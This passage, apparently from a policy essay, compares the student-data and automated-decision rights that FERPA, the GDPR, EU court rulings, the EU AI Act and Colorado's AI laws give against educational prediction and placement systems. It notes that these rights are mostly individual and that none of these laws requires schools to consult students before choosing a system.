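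Suppose a system flags a student partly because of ten absences, four of which a teacher recorded by mistake. FERPA gives the student a way to get those four removed. It is much less useful against a score that the system calculated correctly from accurate records, because the right to amend does not cover disputes about the substance of a judgement such as a grade. If a school ignores them, families have to complain to the Department of Education, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that they cannot sue under FERPA.

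The GDPR gives European students the right to see and correct their data, and to object to processing that a university bases on its public task. The university must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. With some exceptions, students also have the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. Where an exception applies, they can usually demand human review and contest the decision.

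Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make these rights harder to avoid. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A college whose advisers simply follow the scores might face the same argument if the consequences for students were serious enough. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case in 2025, the court held that people have a right to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh the competing interests. FERPA gives families in Nevada no equivalent right against their state's vendor.

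All of these rights belong to individuals. A student who corrects a wrongly recorded absence changes their own score, but not the cut-off or the fairness measure. The GDPR comes closest to collective participation in its rules on impact assessments, which organisations must carry out before high-risk processing. They must seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, but only "where appropriate", and they do not have to follow those views.

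### The EU AI Act and Colorado's replacement law

The EU's AI Act classes several uses of AI in education as high-risk: deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in exams. A model that places students in courses would probably qualify. It is less clear whether early warning systems do, because dropout prediction is not on the list. A system that uses predicted grades to steer students' learning appears to evaluate learning outcomes, but one that only estimates who will leave is harder to classify. A fixed matching formula like San Francisco's may fall outside the Act, since its definition of AI is not meant to cover rules written entirely by people.

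Providers of high-risk systems must make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. The school or college must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must also tell students when it uses such a system to make or support decisions about them, and inform staff and their representatives before using one in the workplace.

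Public institutions, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. They have to describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The AI Act's preamble suggests that they could involve representatives of the affected groups in this assessment, but the binding article does not require this. Providers must examine their data for bias, but the Act does not prescribe a fairness measure or a maximum allowed gap between groups.

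These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the educational uses on the list. The Act's ban on emotion recognition in education, which has narrow medical and safety exceptions, has applied since February 2025. Software that infers students' emotions from their faces, like the kind shown to the Australian students, would generally be illegal in an EU classroom.

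Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It covered decisions about educational enrolment and opportunities, and would have required organisations using such systems to assess the systems' impact and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Lawmakers delayed it until June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law mainly requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones, and let people correct their data and ask for human review. Neither law requires a school or college to consult students before choosing a system or its criteria.
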